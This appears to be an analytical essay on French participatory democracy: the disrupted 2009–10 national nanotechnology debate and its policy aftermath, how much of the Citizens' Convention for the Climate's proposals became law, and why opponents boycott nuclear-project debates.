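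The Grenoble authorities had already tried several forms of participation, but as Lerosier (2015) explains in *Les publics grenoblois peuvent-ils participer ?*, little came of them. In 2004, the conurbation asked a group of social scientists how citizens could take part in local decisions on science. The group recommended a citizens' conference, but the elected officials found this too radical and instead began a series of round tables in 2005, at which an audience of about 300 could hardly speak. In 2006, Vivagora organised six debates in the city. Bensaude-Vincent remembers them as fairly peaceful and useful for identifying people's worries. But Lerosier points out that they were not linked to any decision, and that one organiser admitted disappointment at how few ordinary citizens got involved.

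When the CNDP came to Grenoble on 1 December 2009, residents who followed the subject already had some reason to expect that talking would change nothing. The agenda covered civil liberties, nanomedicine and Clinatec, a local brain-implant research project that the organisers intended to present as a technical subject. Pièces et Main d'œuvre had announced three days earlier, in *Débat bunker* (2009), that it would not take part in a "bogus" debate. Protesters interrupted the meeting within minutes, and it could not go ahead.

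The organisers changed the format to keep the remaining meetings going. The CNDP's *Rapport d'activité 2009/2010* (2010) describes how, when protesters forced a suspension, the speakers moved to another room and held the discussion live on the internet. People at home could send in questions, and so could those who stayed in the hall and followed the discussion on a big screen. Those in the hall felt they should have priority because they had made the effort to come. When the organisers had to cancel a meeting altogether, they invited guests to a private one and broadcast it. The press repeatedly called this a debate without a public, and the CNDP could not really dispute the description.

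In February 2010, such broadcasts from Paris replaced the last three meetings, planned for Montpellier, Nantes and Paris. Laurent attended a closed session that month on "ethics and governance". He had to register online and give his mobile number. The organisers then directed him to a metro station, where a young woman handed him a map. Two guards checked his identity behind an unmarked door, and participants talked in small groups in a basement. His group included the president of the CNDP, an official from the agriculture ministry and a member of a consumer organisation. The consumer representative wanted people to know which products, particularly foods, contained nanomaterials. The official answered that there was "no nano in food". A television crew filmed the conversation as proof that the debate existed.

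The organisers also lost some allies. Vivagora supported the debate at first but criticised the closed sessions. *Révélations*, Pièces et Main d'œuvre's own assessment, dated 15 February, reports that Friends of the Earth left after eleven meetings. The Greens had promised to attend all 17, but by late January they were describing the debate as late and truncated.

Accounts differ on how many meetings took place. Le Quotidien du Médecin counted fewer than ten real exchanges. Bensaude-Vincent writes that the organisers had to cancel debates in five cities, while Pièces et main d'œuvre claimed that half of the 17 were cancelled. The CPDP's *Comptes-rendus et synthèses des réunions publiques*, on the official website, has entries for 14 towns, including Lille and Grenoble, followed by two workshops and a closing session. The totals depend on whether one counts a meeting that stopped after a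 few minutes, or one that continued in a studio.

The attendance figure is more reliable. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La balle dans le camp de l'État*, the meetings attracted 3,216 people, whereas the special commission had hoped for 10,000 to 15,000. Attendance was still slightly higher than at the nuclear waste debate of 2005–06, which drew about 3,000, and the target was probably unrealistic for a subject that few people could define. The total presumably includes many of the protesters, and Pièces et main d'œuvre claimed that the halls in Lyon and Marseille would have been empty without them.

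Written participation was modest too. Organisations submitted 51 stakeholder papers, a third as many as in the equally disrupted Cigéo debate of 2013, and the public left 263 comments online. The debate cost €3.5 million, about €1 million more than the one on nuclear waste.

### What went wrong

Officials mostly blamed the protesters. *Révélations* quotes Dominique Grand, deputy director of the CEA in Grenoble, as saying that a small, very determined group was using the internet to mobilise a few dozen people in each town. Bergougnoux said that Pièces et main d'œuvre was manipulating anarchists and associations. He was more thoughtful on the radio two weeks later, saying that the protesters had found allies among people disappointed with how democracy worked. Laurent heard similar complaints about "radical opposition" from officials in private.

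The protests explain the cancellations, since a few dozen people can stop a public meeting, but they explain the low attendance much less well. Even if the two evenings in Lille and Grenoble had been full, total attendance would have remained far below 10,000. The protests also gave the subject publicity that it would hardly have received otherwise. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Espoirs et malheurs de la démocratie sanitaire* reports 1,175 media items by April 2010, about half of which dealt with the substance. Philippe Deslandes, the president of the CNDP, used this coverage as his first argument that the debate had succeeded.

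The CNDP gave more weight to the breadth of the subject. In a signed message in its activity report, Deslandes accepted that the range of topics must have put people off, and that the word "nanotechnology" covers too many things to mean much to the public. Those who came wanted to learn about the subject more than to debate it, so the experts ended up talking mainly to each other. For any future debate of this kind, Deslandes recommended a narrower question and an information campaign beforehand. The Grenelle's health group had proposed a narrower question for the 2009–10 debate.

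Laurent's research shows why narrowing the subject is hard. The organisers tried to narrow it by giving each town its own theme, but nobody had settled which products counted as "nano". When food companies said they did not use nanomaterials, public officials disputed it, and the audience could not find out who was right. In its final account, the special commission could do little more than call for the substances to be identified and for information about their uses.

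Bensaude-Vincent makes nearly the opposite criticism. She argues that the organisers treated a wide subject too narrowly by asking people to balance risks against benefits. In her view, the public can contribute little to toxicology, which is a matter for specialists, who disagree among themselves. People could have discussed the values behind the research and their fears for privacy, even the far-fetched ones, but the organisers assumed that better information would deal with these. Her criticism of the meetings is persuasive, but she acknowledges that Vivagora's own discussions with companies and consumers later came to concentrate on the toxicity of everyday products, because that was the concern they all shared.

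The timing did more damage than either the breadth or the angle, and the organisers and their critics largely agree on this. Minatec was already open, and just before the debate the State had funded Nano-Innov, a national plan to turn nanotechnology research into industrial products. Deslandes admitted to journalists that this funding did not help to refute people who called the debate a public relations exercise. In the activity report, he writes that the essence of a public debate is whether the country needs the thing under discussion, but that in this case the question seemed out of date or already settled. People often argued about whether particular applications were useful, but they hardly discussed the overall purpose. Bensaude-Vincent concludes that a debate held after the main research decisions was bound to look like a parody.

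Even if the debate had been held earlier, there might not have been a clear decision for it to influence. The ministries had not proposed a draft law or a budget that the public could amend. Lerosier cites the sociologists Pierre-Benoît Joly and Alain Kaufmann, who had worked on the 2004 commission in Grenoble and argued that nanotechnology no longer involved single, separate decisions. City councils, national agencies, European programmes and companies had each committed themselves partly because the others had. A debate on whether to label food and cosmetics that contain nanomaterials would have given the government a specific proposal to accept or refuse, but it would not have satisfied opponents who rejected the whole programme.

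Laurent, who calls the debate a state experiment, therefore thinks that how each side understood it matters more than whether it succeeded. The CNDP believed that the procedure it had developed for motorways and power lines was neutral and could be applied to nanotechnology. Opponents saw the procedure as part of the government's nanotechnology policy, and the government had included the debate in its plan for "responsible" development. If the opponents were right, no change of venue or format could have persuaded them to take part.

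Before the national debate, the Paris region had commissioned a citizens' conference on nanotechnology that avoided such a clash. At the conference, run by the polling company IFOP, fifteen citizens heard experts and concluded that nanotechnology was economically unavoidable but needed strict regulation. The organisers told Laurent that one member had been difficult because he kept asking whether anyone needed nanotechnology at all. The facilitator worked hard to contain him so that the panel could produce the "reasonable opinion" that IFOP's clients expected. The conference was calm partly because the organisers could choose the participants and steer discussion away from the question of need.

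### The government's reply

The special commission delivered its account of the debate on 13 April 2010, together with the CNDP's closing report. Participants had been astonished to learn that more than 1,000 products with manufactured nanoparticles were already on sale, and that only 3% of nanotechnology programme budgets went to research on their toxicity. They asked for labels, a way of tracing the materials, much more toxicity research and a say in how the field was governed. Some wanted a general or partial moratorium. France Nature Environnement had asked since 2006 for one on consumer products that touch the body, except medicines. Its national secretary, José Cambou, still defended the debate because it had turned a specialist subject into one that ordinary people discussed.

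Unlike other project owners, ministries had no duty under the environmental code to report back after a debate on general options. Parliament added this duty in July 2010, in the second Grenelle law. In August, the ecology ministry told a member of Parliament that the seven ministries were still analysing the contributions and would publish their plans soon. The government did not respond to the debate until early 2012. *FRANCE* (2012), a report by Inf'OGM, a news service that covers genetically modified organisms, lists the government's promises of more toxicology, labelling, training and dialogue, and notes that it would not impose a moratorium while it carried them out.

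These promises came with almost no new money. Françoise Lavarde, who handled the matter at the ministry, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the seven ministries had chosen measures they could carry out. According to the newspaper, they would rely on existing budgets, apart from tens of millions of euros that the national research agency was distributing to projects. Lavarde also thought the debate had revealed a lack of scientific culture in French society, an explanation that critics like Bensaude-Vincent had rejected.

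Two of the promises, an official website about nanotechnology and a permanent online forum, directly addressed the public's demand for information and continuing discussion. Bensaude-Vincent, writing nine years later, says that the government created neither. A small group of citizens did part of the job instead by running an information site that Vivagora had started and that became an independent association in 2011.

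### A register that was already in the law

The most substantial measure after the debate was a decree of February 2012 that obliged companies to declare to the State the "substances in a nanoparticulate state" that they handle. Laurent writes that France was the first country to introduce such a duty. The declaration responds to what participants had asked for, but Parliament had already created the duty in the Grenelle law of August 2009, the same law that provided for the debate. In its answer of August 2010 (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 79816*), the government mentioned the declaration among the provisions already in the two Grenelle laws and presented its future plans as an addition to them.

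The debate could still have influenced the details, since the 2009 law had not defined the substances. Laurent traces much of the definition to a 2011 European Commission recommendation instead. It covers materials in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The French decree used the same criteria, but only for manufactured materials that consist of nanoparticles or are likely to release them. The nanotechnology committee of the French standards body, AFNOR, objected that no standard method existed for measuring what the decree required. The head of the ecology ministry's chemicals office did not deny this, but told Laurent that although the category was "impure", the State had to start somewhere if it wanted to know what was going on.

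The debate may have helped to keep the measure from being dropped during the two and a half years between the law and the decree. Catherine Larrieu, a senior official at the ecology ministry, said the State had learned from the debate that people wanted standards and traceability. This is plausible, but the decree arrived later than the ministry had announced, and the ministries already had a legal duty to act. The debate probably gave them an extra reason to do so.

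The register also fell short of what participants had wanted. Companies report to ANSES, the public agency for health and safety, so that the State can see which companies use which nanomaterials, but this doesn't tell shoppers what is in a product such as sun cream. Labels on cosmetics came instead from the European Parliament, which had added them to a European regulation in 2009. The French government promised to press for wider labelling in Europe.

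Before the closing report appeared, the research ministry told the Assemblée nationale that it was preparing to propose forms of debate other than the CNDP's. The next subject was synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. An official observatory planned nine two-hour dialogues on it for 2013 and 2014. Activists disrupted the first on 25 April 2013, and the other eight never took place. Bensaude-Vincent suspects that the disruption was a convenient excuse for cancelling them.

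## How much of the citizens' climate convention became law?

France has carried out about a fifth of the climate convention's recommendations as the members wrote them and about half in a modified form, according to *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025). The nanotechnology debate had achieved much less. For the climate convention, by contrast, the government asked the members to write measures precise enough to become law, and President Macron promised to pass the results on "without filter".

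### The bargain behind the convention

The convention grew out of a protest against climate policy. In November 2018, people in yellow vests began occupying roundabouts to oppose a planned rise in the carbon tax, a lower speed limit on country roads and tax cuts for the rich. The government responded with a national debate that included about 10,000 local meetings and 18 regional conferences. At each conference, 70 to 100 people drawn by lot talked for a day and a half. A group of activists, the Gilets citoyens, wanted the government to go further, and in April 2019 Macron announced a citizens' assembly on climate.

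*“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agreement in which the president would send the citizens' measures, unchanged, to a referendum, to Parliament or to the ministries. In return, the citizens had to produce texts that were ready to use. In his letter of July 2019, which set the 40% emissions target, the prime minister called the process a "co-construction of solutions" but did not explain who would construct what.

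A governance committee set the convention's agenda and invited the speakers. It had 15 members, plus two seats that convention members took in turn, and its co-chairs, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, both came from think tanks. The committee appointed 19 experts to advise on technical matters and six lawyers to turn the proposals into legal language. Giraudet and colleagues knew of no other citizens' assembly with its own legal drafters. A separate body of three people monitored the fairness of the process.

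To find the members, the organisers generated 300,000 random telephone numbers and reached 11,400 people. From those willing to take part, they chose 190 who roughly matched the French population in age, gender, education, occupation, region and type of settlement. The figure of 150 members is approximate, because the organisers eventually summoned 178 people, of whom 104 came to every session and 56 to some. Each received €84 a day, or €1,462 over the full period, plus help with childcare and lost income. The convention cost €6.7 million instead of the planned €4.5 million, about four times as much as the public debate on the Gravelines reactors.

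### From first ideas to 149 proposals

The members first met on 4 October 2019. The organisers assigned them at random to five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. After introductory talks by climate scientists, the groups heard experts and began to draft measures. Between sessions, the facilitators compiled the drafts, the technical advisers assessed them and the lawyers rewrote them. The members then started another round of changes to the revised texts.

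The convention's members had expected to finish in early February 2020, after six weekends. They asked for a seventh, and a strike over pensions almost stopped public transport for more than a month. The first Covid lockdown then pushed the final session back to 19–21 June.

Some of the members' recommendations were far-reaching, such as making building renovation compulsory by 2040. Mehr Demokratie's *French climate assembly adopts recommendations* also lists a duty to make products repairable, a ban on advertising large SUVs and other goods with a high carbon footprint, and renegotiation of the European Union's trade agreement with Canada.

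At the last session, the members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks. They rejected one block, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours, which many of them found unrealistic. A lower motorway speed limit passed with only 60% of the votes, while all the other blocks received at least 85%. The members also approved 75 ways of paying for the programme, including more public debt and new taxes on wealth, advertising and unhealthy food. The technical advisers estimated that the measures would cost about €6 billion a year.

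Nobody had calculated whether the package would meet the target. The advisers graded the likely effect of each measure on a rough scale from low to high, and the members saw these grades only a few days before they voted. The lack of a combined estimate is a serious gap for a convention whose mandate set a numerical target, though Giraudet and colleagues think the organisers lacked the resources for a full analysis.

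### What "without filter" came to mean

On 29 June 2020, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals and vetoed the other three with what he called "jokers". He thought the members' new wording for the preamble to the Constitution risked placing the protection of nature above all liberties, and that a 4% tax on company dividends would make France less competitive. He also refused the lower motorway speed limit, saying he had made a similar mistake before. An earlier cut to the speed limit on country roads had been one of the yellow vests' first grievances.

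The government then handled the accepted proposals in different ways. In July, it announced the first it would carry out by decree, including an end to heated café terraces. It put others into the economic recovery plan or the budget, and about 40 into a climate bill. It pursued a few at the European level. For example, the members had asked for limits on digital advertising, and the government replied that it would support more transparency through the European laws then under negotiation.

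A proposal that went through the budget could be greatly weakened without anyone formally refusing it. The members wanted to replace the household waste tax with a fairer system that encouraged people to throw less away. In the 2021 budget, Parliament gave local authorities seven years instead of five to try out a charge based on the amount of waste. Réseau Action Climat, a network of climate campaigners, pointed out that it was now up to each authority to use the option.

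The climate bill was the most visible test of the promise. While drafting it, ministers discussed it with the convention's members at several meetings, one of which Macron attended in December 2020. The government presented the bill on 10 February 2021, and according to the record of the Assemblée nationale (2021), the special committee examining it heard members of the convention first. Deputies then proposed more than 7,000 amendments. The two houses agreed on a text in July, and it became the law of 22 August 2021 on climate and resilience.

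The government estimated in its impact study that the bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the 40% target. The High Council on Climate, the State's independent advisory body, found weaknesses in the study and suggested that the real effect would be smaller. The citizens' package had never been fully assessed either, so it is impossible to say how much of the shortfall came from the government's changes.

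The members had also asked for a referendum on writing climate protection into Article 1 of the Constitution. Macron agreed, but Parliament did not give him the support he needed, so the referendum never took place.

Berghmans (2024), a researcher at the French policy institute IDDRI and one of Giraudet's co-authors, calls the mandate ambiguous. He thinks there were filters in practice, and that this was arguably right. No president can promise that Parliament will pass a bill unchanged, and few people would want a president to have that power. However, this argument defends only the changes Parliament made. Macron could have sent the members' legal texts to the deputies unchanged, but the government rewrote them first. Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention*, an assessment from Pech's think tank, recommends putting the sponsor's commitment into law so that future participants can hold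 the sponsor to it.

### Why the counts differ

*Citizens panel slams French government response*, published by Modern Ghana, reports that in February 2021 the government said it had implemented 75 of the proposals and was implementing 71 more. Those figures add up to 146, the number of proposals Macron had accepted, so the government was counting every accepted proposal as implemented or under way, including some it had dropped. For instance, the members had wanted to stop television and radio games from offering products with a high carbon footprint as prizes, but the government only encouraged the media to include this in their voluntary climate plans.

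That example comes from the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021), in which the convention's own technical advisers compared its proposals with the government's response. They used labels such as "implemented", "partly implemented", "very partly implemented", "replaced" and "not implemented". Their comments let readers follow a single measure and see what its label covers.

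In one proposal, the members wanted all shops to offer 35% of their products loose, without packaging, by 2025 and 50% by 2030. They also wanted to impose the same percentages on the purchasing organisations that supply supermarkets, and to make shops provide reusable containers. The convention's lawyers had warned that the dates were probably unrealistic, because Parliament would need time to pass a law and suppliers time to adapt. The lawyers also saw no legal need for a separate duty on the purchasing organisations.

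The bill set a single target of 20% by 2030, only for shops larger than 400 square metres. The government stressed that this was about four times the existing supply, but by the same arithmetic the members had asked for ten times. According to Foulon and Delage in *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, the bill also measured the 20% as a share of the sales area, whereas the members had meant a share of the products on offer. The final law kept the target. The technical advisers fairly classed the proposal as "partly implemented", but the label does not show that the smaller shops and the intermediate deadline had been dropped and the percentage cut by more than half.

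A measure could be classed as "implemented" even if the government had changed the members' text. The members wanted a compulsory carbon score on all products and services from 2024. The bill instead provided for a broader environmental label that would give prominence to the effect on the climate. This label would become compulsory only five years after trials had ended, and only if European law allowed it. The bill also dropped the requirement that the information take up at least half of the label. The advisers still classed the measure as "implemented" because the bill kept to the measure's purpose. Foulon and Delage, of the climate consultancy Carbone 4, listed it among the measures that the bill did not adopt as written.

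Overall, Foulon and Delage counted 18 proposals adopted unchanged and 26 not adopted at all as of May 2021, which leaves 105 adopted in part. They were particularly critical of the rule on domestic flights. The convention's members had wanted to ban flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, but the bill reduced the threshold to two and a half. According to Foulon and Delage, the narrower ban affected only five routes, none of them profitable for Air France.

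Other tallies were less favourable. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) reports that the State rejected more than half of the proposals. European Alternatives, an activist organisation, counted only 15 as effectively implemented. According to Réseau Action Climat, in CDURABLE.info's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), about 30 of the 51 measures that the government then listed as partly or fully implemented fell far short of what the citizens had asked for.

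| Count | Date | Adopted as written | Adopted in part or modified | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French government | February 2021 | 75 "implemented" | 71 "being implemented" | 3 vetoed |
| Foulon and Delage | May 2021 | 18 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
| Courant | June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| European Alternatives | April to June 2021 | 15 (10%) | No figure | No figure |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

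All the counts except the government's put the share of measures that the State adopted as written between 10% and 20%. They differ mainly in how they treat diluted measures. Someone who treats a much weaker version as a rejection will get a figure like Courant's, and someone who accepts any step in the same direction will get one closer to Foulon and Delage's. The government avoids this problem by measuring activity, so it can list a measure as "being implemented" for years, even in a form very different from what the citizens proposed.

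The 2021 counts were also made before the final law passed or while many of its decrees had yet to be issued. Averchenkova and colleagues could see what happened over the following years, which is a good reason to prefer their figures. Applied to all 149 proposals, these figures give about 30 adopted as written, 76 adopted in modified form and 43 not adopted. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study, and Tubiana was running that foundation when she co-chaired the convention's governance committee. The foundation may have welcomed a favourable result, but the 20% share adopted as written does not reflect well on Macron's promise.

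The study concludes that the convention had more influence on policy than people generally assume. It also finds that the government was selective, preferring incentives to regulation and responding better to detailed proposals than to vague ones. In one example from the advisers' comments, the members had proposed messages encouraging people to consume less. The government answered that they had not been precise enough about which products they meant, and left the matter to voluntary commitments by companies.

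Detail probably helped, because a ministry can copy a finished text more easily than a vague one and can less easily claim to have misunderstood it. But the most precise proposals may also have been those on which experts already agreed, or for which officials had their own plans, and this could also explain their success. Precision did not protect the targets for loose goods, which came with percentages and dates. The advisers said the proposals on environmental education were too detailed for the bill to include in full, but still classed the main one as implemented.

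Averchenkova and colleagues also credit the convention with setting part of the political agenda, because some of its recommendations had not been part of the established debate. A count of adopted measures does not capture this effect, which may not have lasted. A recent overview by Avosetta, a network of environmental lawyers, describes the 2021 law as a watered-down version of the citizens' proposals and as the latest sign of a broad French consensus on climate policy that held until the early 2020s.

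### The members' own verdict

The members formally judged the government's response at an eighth session in February 2021, shortly before Parliament debated the bill. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. When asked whether it would make the 40% target achievable in a spirit of social justice, they gave it 2.5. Averages by theme ranged from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance.

Some of these marks were protest votes. On the question about the government's follow-up, about 20 of the 96 valid marks were zeros given regardless of what the advisers had found, and about 20 people did the same in many votes on particular measures. Without those zeros, the average on the follow-up question would still have been only about 4.2. The members were judging the bill against a promise to leave their proposals unchanged, so they were likely to be disappointed even if the government had adopted most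 of their ideas in some form. They gave citizens' assemblies a much higher mark, 7.6 out of 10, for their potential to improve democratic life.

### How far organisers and experts steered the result

The governance committee influenced the convention most before the members arrived, when it organised the groups around how people live and consume. This left energy supply, including nuclear power, mostly outside the discussion. Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *The Citizens' Convention on Climate*, a critique from the left, argues that the proposals also ignored companies such as the oil producer Total and French banks' investments in fossil fuels abroad.

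The members could still change the agenda, and they did so on the carbon tax, the most sensitive subject. The committee had planned a special group on it, and in a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 members supported raising the tax to limit emissions. At the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion between economists, saying they had not come to make up for the government's failures. The subject never returned to the agenda. By the final session, 57% of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase. This is good evidence that the organisers did not control the convention, but it is less reassuring about the quality of the deliberation, because a handful of people ended a discussion that many others had been willing to have.

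Giraudet and colleagues found several weaknesses in the use of experts. The committee did not always explain why it had invited a speaker or distinguish researchers from advocates. Experts who disagreed spoke in turn but could not challenge each other's evidence. Members sometimes did not get the speakers they asked for. Giraudet and colleagues also saw advisers push for certain measures or discard others, and one of the committee's co-chairs spoke as an expert. Facilitators stepped in to defend the members' views only some of the time.

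The voting procedure probably inflated the majorities. The members learned the rules only a few hours before the final votes, and many objected to voting on measures in blocks, because they could not reject one measure without rejecting the whole block. Each member had also worked on only about a fifth of the measures and had to trust the other groups for the rest. Approval of 90% or more therefore reflects trust in fellow members as much as agreement with each proposal.

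The researchers nevertheless concluded that the citizens remained responsible for the result. Members mostly chose the ideas, and the advisers and lawyers refined them. In a survey at the last session, members said the organisers and advisers had helped them express their intentions but had rarely suggested measures they had not thought of themselves. Only 63 people answered, and participants may not notice every influence on them. Jean-Michel Fourniau, a co-author of the paper, had sat on the governance committee, as disclosed in the preprint (Giraudet, 2022).

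Their conclusion is more convincing for some proposals than for others. The lower speed limit and the rules for the food industry went well beyond what most of the experts had suggested, and making "ecocide", or severe damage to nature, a crime went beyond the prime minister's request. But the measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected the experts' views. The 2025 finding about detail is therefore difficult to use as advice. Much of the detail came from the lawyers and technical advisers, so a convention that tries to improve its proposals' chances of adoption will probably have to give such people a larger role.

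### Whether the members spoke for the wider public

The members resembled the French population reasonably well in most respects. They included somewhat too many managers and professionals (14% compared with 9% in the population) and too few skilled industrial workers (8% compared with 13%). The Paris region was also overrepresented. In surveys with the same questions, members and the public had similar political leanings, but the members were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people.

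This was to be expected, because people who don't care about the climate are less likely to give up seven weekends for it. The organisers of the British climate assembly, which also met in 2020, took attitudes to climate change into account when selecting members, but the French organisers did not. Doing so would have reduced the bias but not removed it, since a sceptic who agrees to take part may still be more open to persuasion than one who declines.

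The members generally did not see themselves as representatives. In the first session, 36% said they would speak for themselves, and only 19% said they would speak for the broader public. Outsiders sent about 3,400 contributions through the convention's website, but the members barely used them, partly because they already had too much to read.

The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people in spring 2020 and another 1,000 that autumn. More than 65% of respondents supported each of the measures presented as candidates for a referendum. Only 42% knew about the convention in the autumn, but a June 2020 poll cited by Carnegie Endowment (2020) found that seven in ten French people had heard of the proposals, so the level of awareness depends a good deal on the question and the timing. Of the autumn respondents who knew about the convention, 74% doubted that its members were representative. Many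 respondents also expected the government to adopt only the measures it liked. They seem to have approved of the proposals without much faith in the people who wrote them or in the government.

A referendum could have shown whether this support was real. The prime minister's letter allowed the members to request one, subject to the president's agreement, and prominent organisers encouraged them to. The members asked for a referendum on the constitutional changes and the crime of ecocide, but between 60% and 80% voted against submitting their technical measures. Some feared that people who had not spent months on the subject would vote less wisely, or would just vote for or against Macron. Others dreaded having to campaign. Their decision left the government and Parliament free to modify the technical measures without overruling a popular vote. Macron could have refused to hold a referendum,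 though, and one might have failed, since support in a survey can collapse during a campaign.

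## Why do opponents boycott these debates, and does boycotting work?

Debates on nuclear projects face the most determined refusals. The CNDP acknowledges in its own review, *Nucléaire* (2022), that all 11 debates and consultations it organised on nuclear power between 2004 and early 2022 met with demonstrations, disruption, rival debates or boycotts. Those who refused often had good reason to think the State had already decided. Their boycotts brought them publicity and pushed the organisers to adopt new formats, but did not stop Cigéo or the nanotechnology programme.

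### The case for refusal

Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Grenoble group that campaigned against the nanotechnology debate, made the fullest case for boycotting. Its *Notes à l'intention des opposants à l'enfouissement des déchets nucléaires en Meuse/Haute-Marne* addressed the opponents of Cigéo in August 2013. When Andra asked for the Cigéo debate, it wrote that the debate should allow it to present the project's progress since 2006. The group took this to mean that Cigéo would go ahead whatever people said. It argued that opponents had nothing to gain by attending, since the closing report binds nobody.

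Pièces et main d'œuvre also thought opponents had something to lose by taking part. In its view, participation draws people into a kind of complicity that always ends in the lowest common denominator, teaches project owners which objections to prepare for, and lets them claim afterwards that everyone had a hearing. The group's slogan for this is "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" (to make people participate is to make them accept). It attributes the phrase to sociologists who worked for France Télécom, the telephone company, on how people use new technologies. But its 2009 tract against the Grenoble meeting, *Débat bidon dans un bunker*, doesn't cite a document in which they wrote it, so it is safer to treat the slogan as the group's own thesis.

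The notes also criticise the CNDP's neutrality. They compare the State and industry to a piece of lead on one side of a scale, and their critics to a feather on the other. If a neutral organiser adds the same weight to both sides, the side with the lead is still heavier.

### Had the State already decided?

On nuclear power, the CNDP largely agrees with its critics. Parliament endorsed a new type of reactor in an energy law before the debate on building one at Flamanville, in Normandy, had ended. France and its partners agreed in 2005 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, but the public debate on it took place in 2006. The President announced another reactor at Penly before the 2010 debate on it. When the CNDP held a debate on the State's energy programme in 2018, the government expressly ruled out discussing whether France needed nuclear power, because a 2015 law had set the targets.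 The CNDP concluded in 2022 that the public had never had the chance to debate that question.

The claim is much weaker for debates in general. Archimbaud (2025) says in *L'importance du débat public et de la Commission qui l'organise* that owners abandon a third of projects after a debate, change another third profoundly and carry on with the rest as first planned. Archimbaud is a former vice-president of the CNDP and was defending it against calls for its abolition, and an owner may drop a project for reasons unrelated to the debate. Some changes are easy to verify, though. Jouanno (2023), who was president of the CNDP when it published the nuclear review, cites one in *Nucléaire et renouvelables*: after a debate in 2022, the ecology ministry moved an offshore wind farm near the island of Oléron entirely out of a marine nature park. Opponents of wind farms seem to have better reason to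 attend than opponents of reactors.

### Does taking part make people accept?

The slogan is a poor prediction of how participants behave. During the Penly debate, France Nature Environnement asked the CNDP for an independent study of energy policies that could replace the reactor. Based on the study, it decided that the reactor was unnecessary and called for a moratorium. A collective opposed to the reactor also joined the debate, while the Sortir du nucléaire network boycotted it. Chambru (2011), in *L’espace public contemporain au prisme des formes de résistance à l’injonction participative*, found that the collective and the network gave the same reasons for their opposite choices. Both wanted to discredit the official debate and to have a democratic one on nuclear policy as a whole.

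The Flamanville debate did not calm the opposition either. About 15,000 people had marched against the reactor in Paris in January 2004, long before the debate. Two months after the debate ended, 30,000 marched in Cherbourg, and in March 2007, 62,000 marched across five cities. Chambru thinks the debate intensified the conflict and gave the movement a platform. This is plausible, but the movement was already growing.

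The slogan better describes what promoters gain. Around 2000, the political scientist Cécile Blatrix, in *Utilité publique et "démocratie participative"*, studied the debates on a high-speed railway between the Rhine and the Rhône. When opponents later questioned the need for the line, its supporters could answer that there had already been a debate. Opposing the line in principle became harder to justify, and opponents came to look like neighbours protecting their own land. Andra likewise cited the 2005–06 debate when it defended burial in 2014. A brochure by Les Voix du Nucléaire (2025), a pro-nuclear group that takes part in these debates, openly lists greater legitimacy for projects among the benefits to their owners.

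But promoters gain this advantage once the debate has been held, whoever attended. Andra could cite the 2005–06 debate despite the boycott, and the CNDP still treated the 2013 Cigéo debate as valid twelve years later. A boycott can therefore deprive a promoter of legitimacy only if outsiders hear about it and find it justified. Staying away quietly may even help the project. Blatrix observed that inquiry commissioners tended to see the few objectors as marginal and to count everyone else as a silent majority in favour.

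Jouanno warns that project owners who come to "educate" the public will meet with distrust. She sees a debate as a way to identify the conditions under which a project is feasible, not to produce acceptance. The distinction is reasonable, but it offers little to people who do not want the project under any conditions.

### Does refusal leave the floor to promoters?

Organisers reply that a boycott mainly hurts the boycotters' own side. Jouanno points out that the decision-maker will not hear all the arguments if part of the public refuses to come. Archimbaud considers public debate a counterweight that favours the weak, such as associations, rural politicians and people without an organisation behind them. The Penly study and the counter-analysis that critical experts wrote for the first waste debate support his view, because both gave critics expertise they might have struggled to pay for.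 After the 2019 debate on the national waste plan, the State also made a concession to people who had taken part by promising to restart research on alternatives to burial, though it did not reverse the choice of burial.

The 2019 debate also shows that promoters do not automatically dominate the discussion. Opponents of the debate disrupted a few sessions, and the CNDP (2019) regretted that fewer non-specialists had come than it had hoped. But environmental associations still took part, and the complaint of bias afterwards came from a pro-nuclear group, Sauvons le climat. It called the debate a play in 23 acts that had given wide exposure to irrational fears.

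Disrupting a meeting silences others far more than staying away does. At Bar-le-Duc in 2013, the noise also prevented a politician who opposed Cigéo from explaining why. The imbalance in resources that Pièces et main d'œuvre describes is a good reason to demand independent studies and money for critics, but it hardly justifies stopping people from speaking.

### What refusal obtained

The clearest gain was publicity. *Le rôle des médias dans le débat sur la gestion des déchets*, a study of 144 press articles and broadcasts on Cigéo from 2011 to 2013, counted the people and organisations that journalists used as sources, counting each source once per item.

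| Source | Regional newspaper | National newspapers | Radio | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents who boycotted the debate | 32 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Opponents who took part | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Andra | 17 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Special commission | 15 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Journalists turned to boycotters 67 times and to participating opponents eight times. The gap probably exaggerates the advantage of boycotting, because many associations had joined the boycott, which left fewer participating opponents to interview. Part of the sample also came from Andra's collection of press cuttings. Still, the result fits the taunt that Pièces et main d'œuvre made in its notes, asking whether anyone remembers what the environmental groups said in the nanotechnology debate.

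However, much of this coverage was about the cancelled meetings. When two opponents agreed to discuss Cigéo with Andra on national radio in June 2013, they raised subjects that reporters had neglected, including the corrosion of the waste packages and doubts about whether the clay was impermeable. The boycott made the conflict visible, but opponents had to debate Andra for the public to hear their technical objections.

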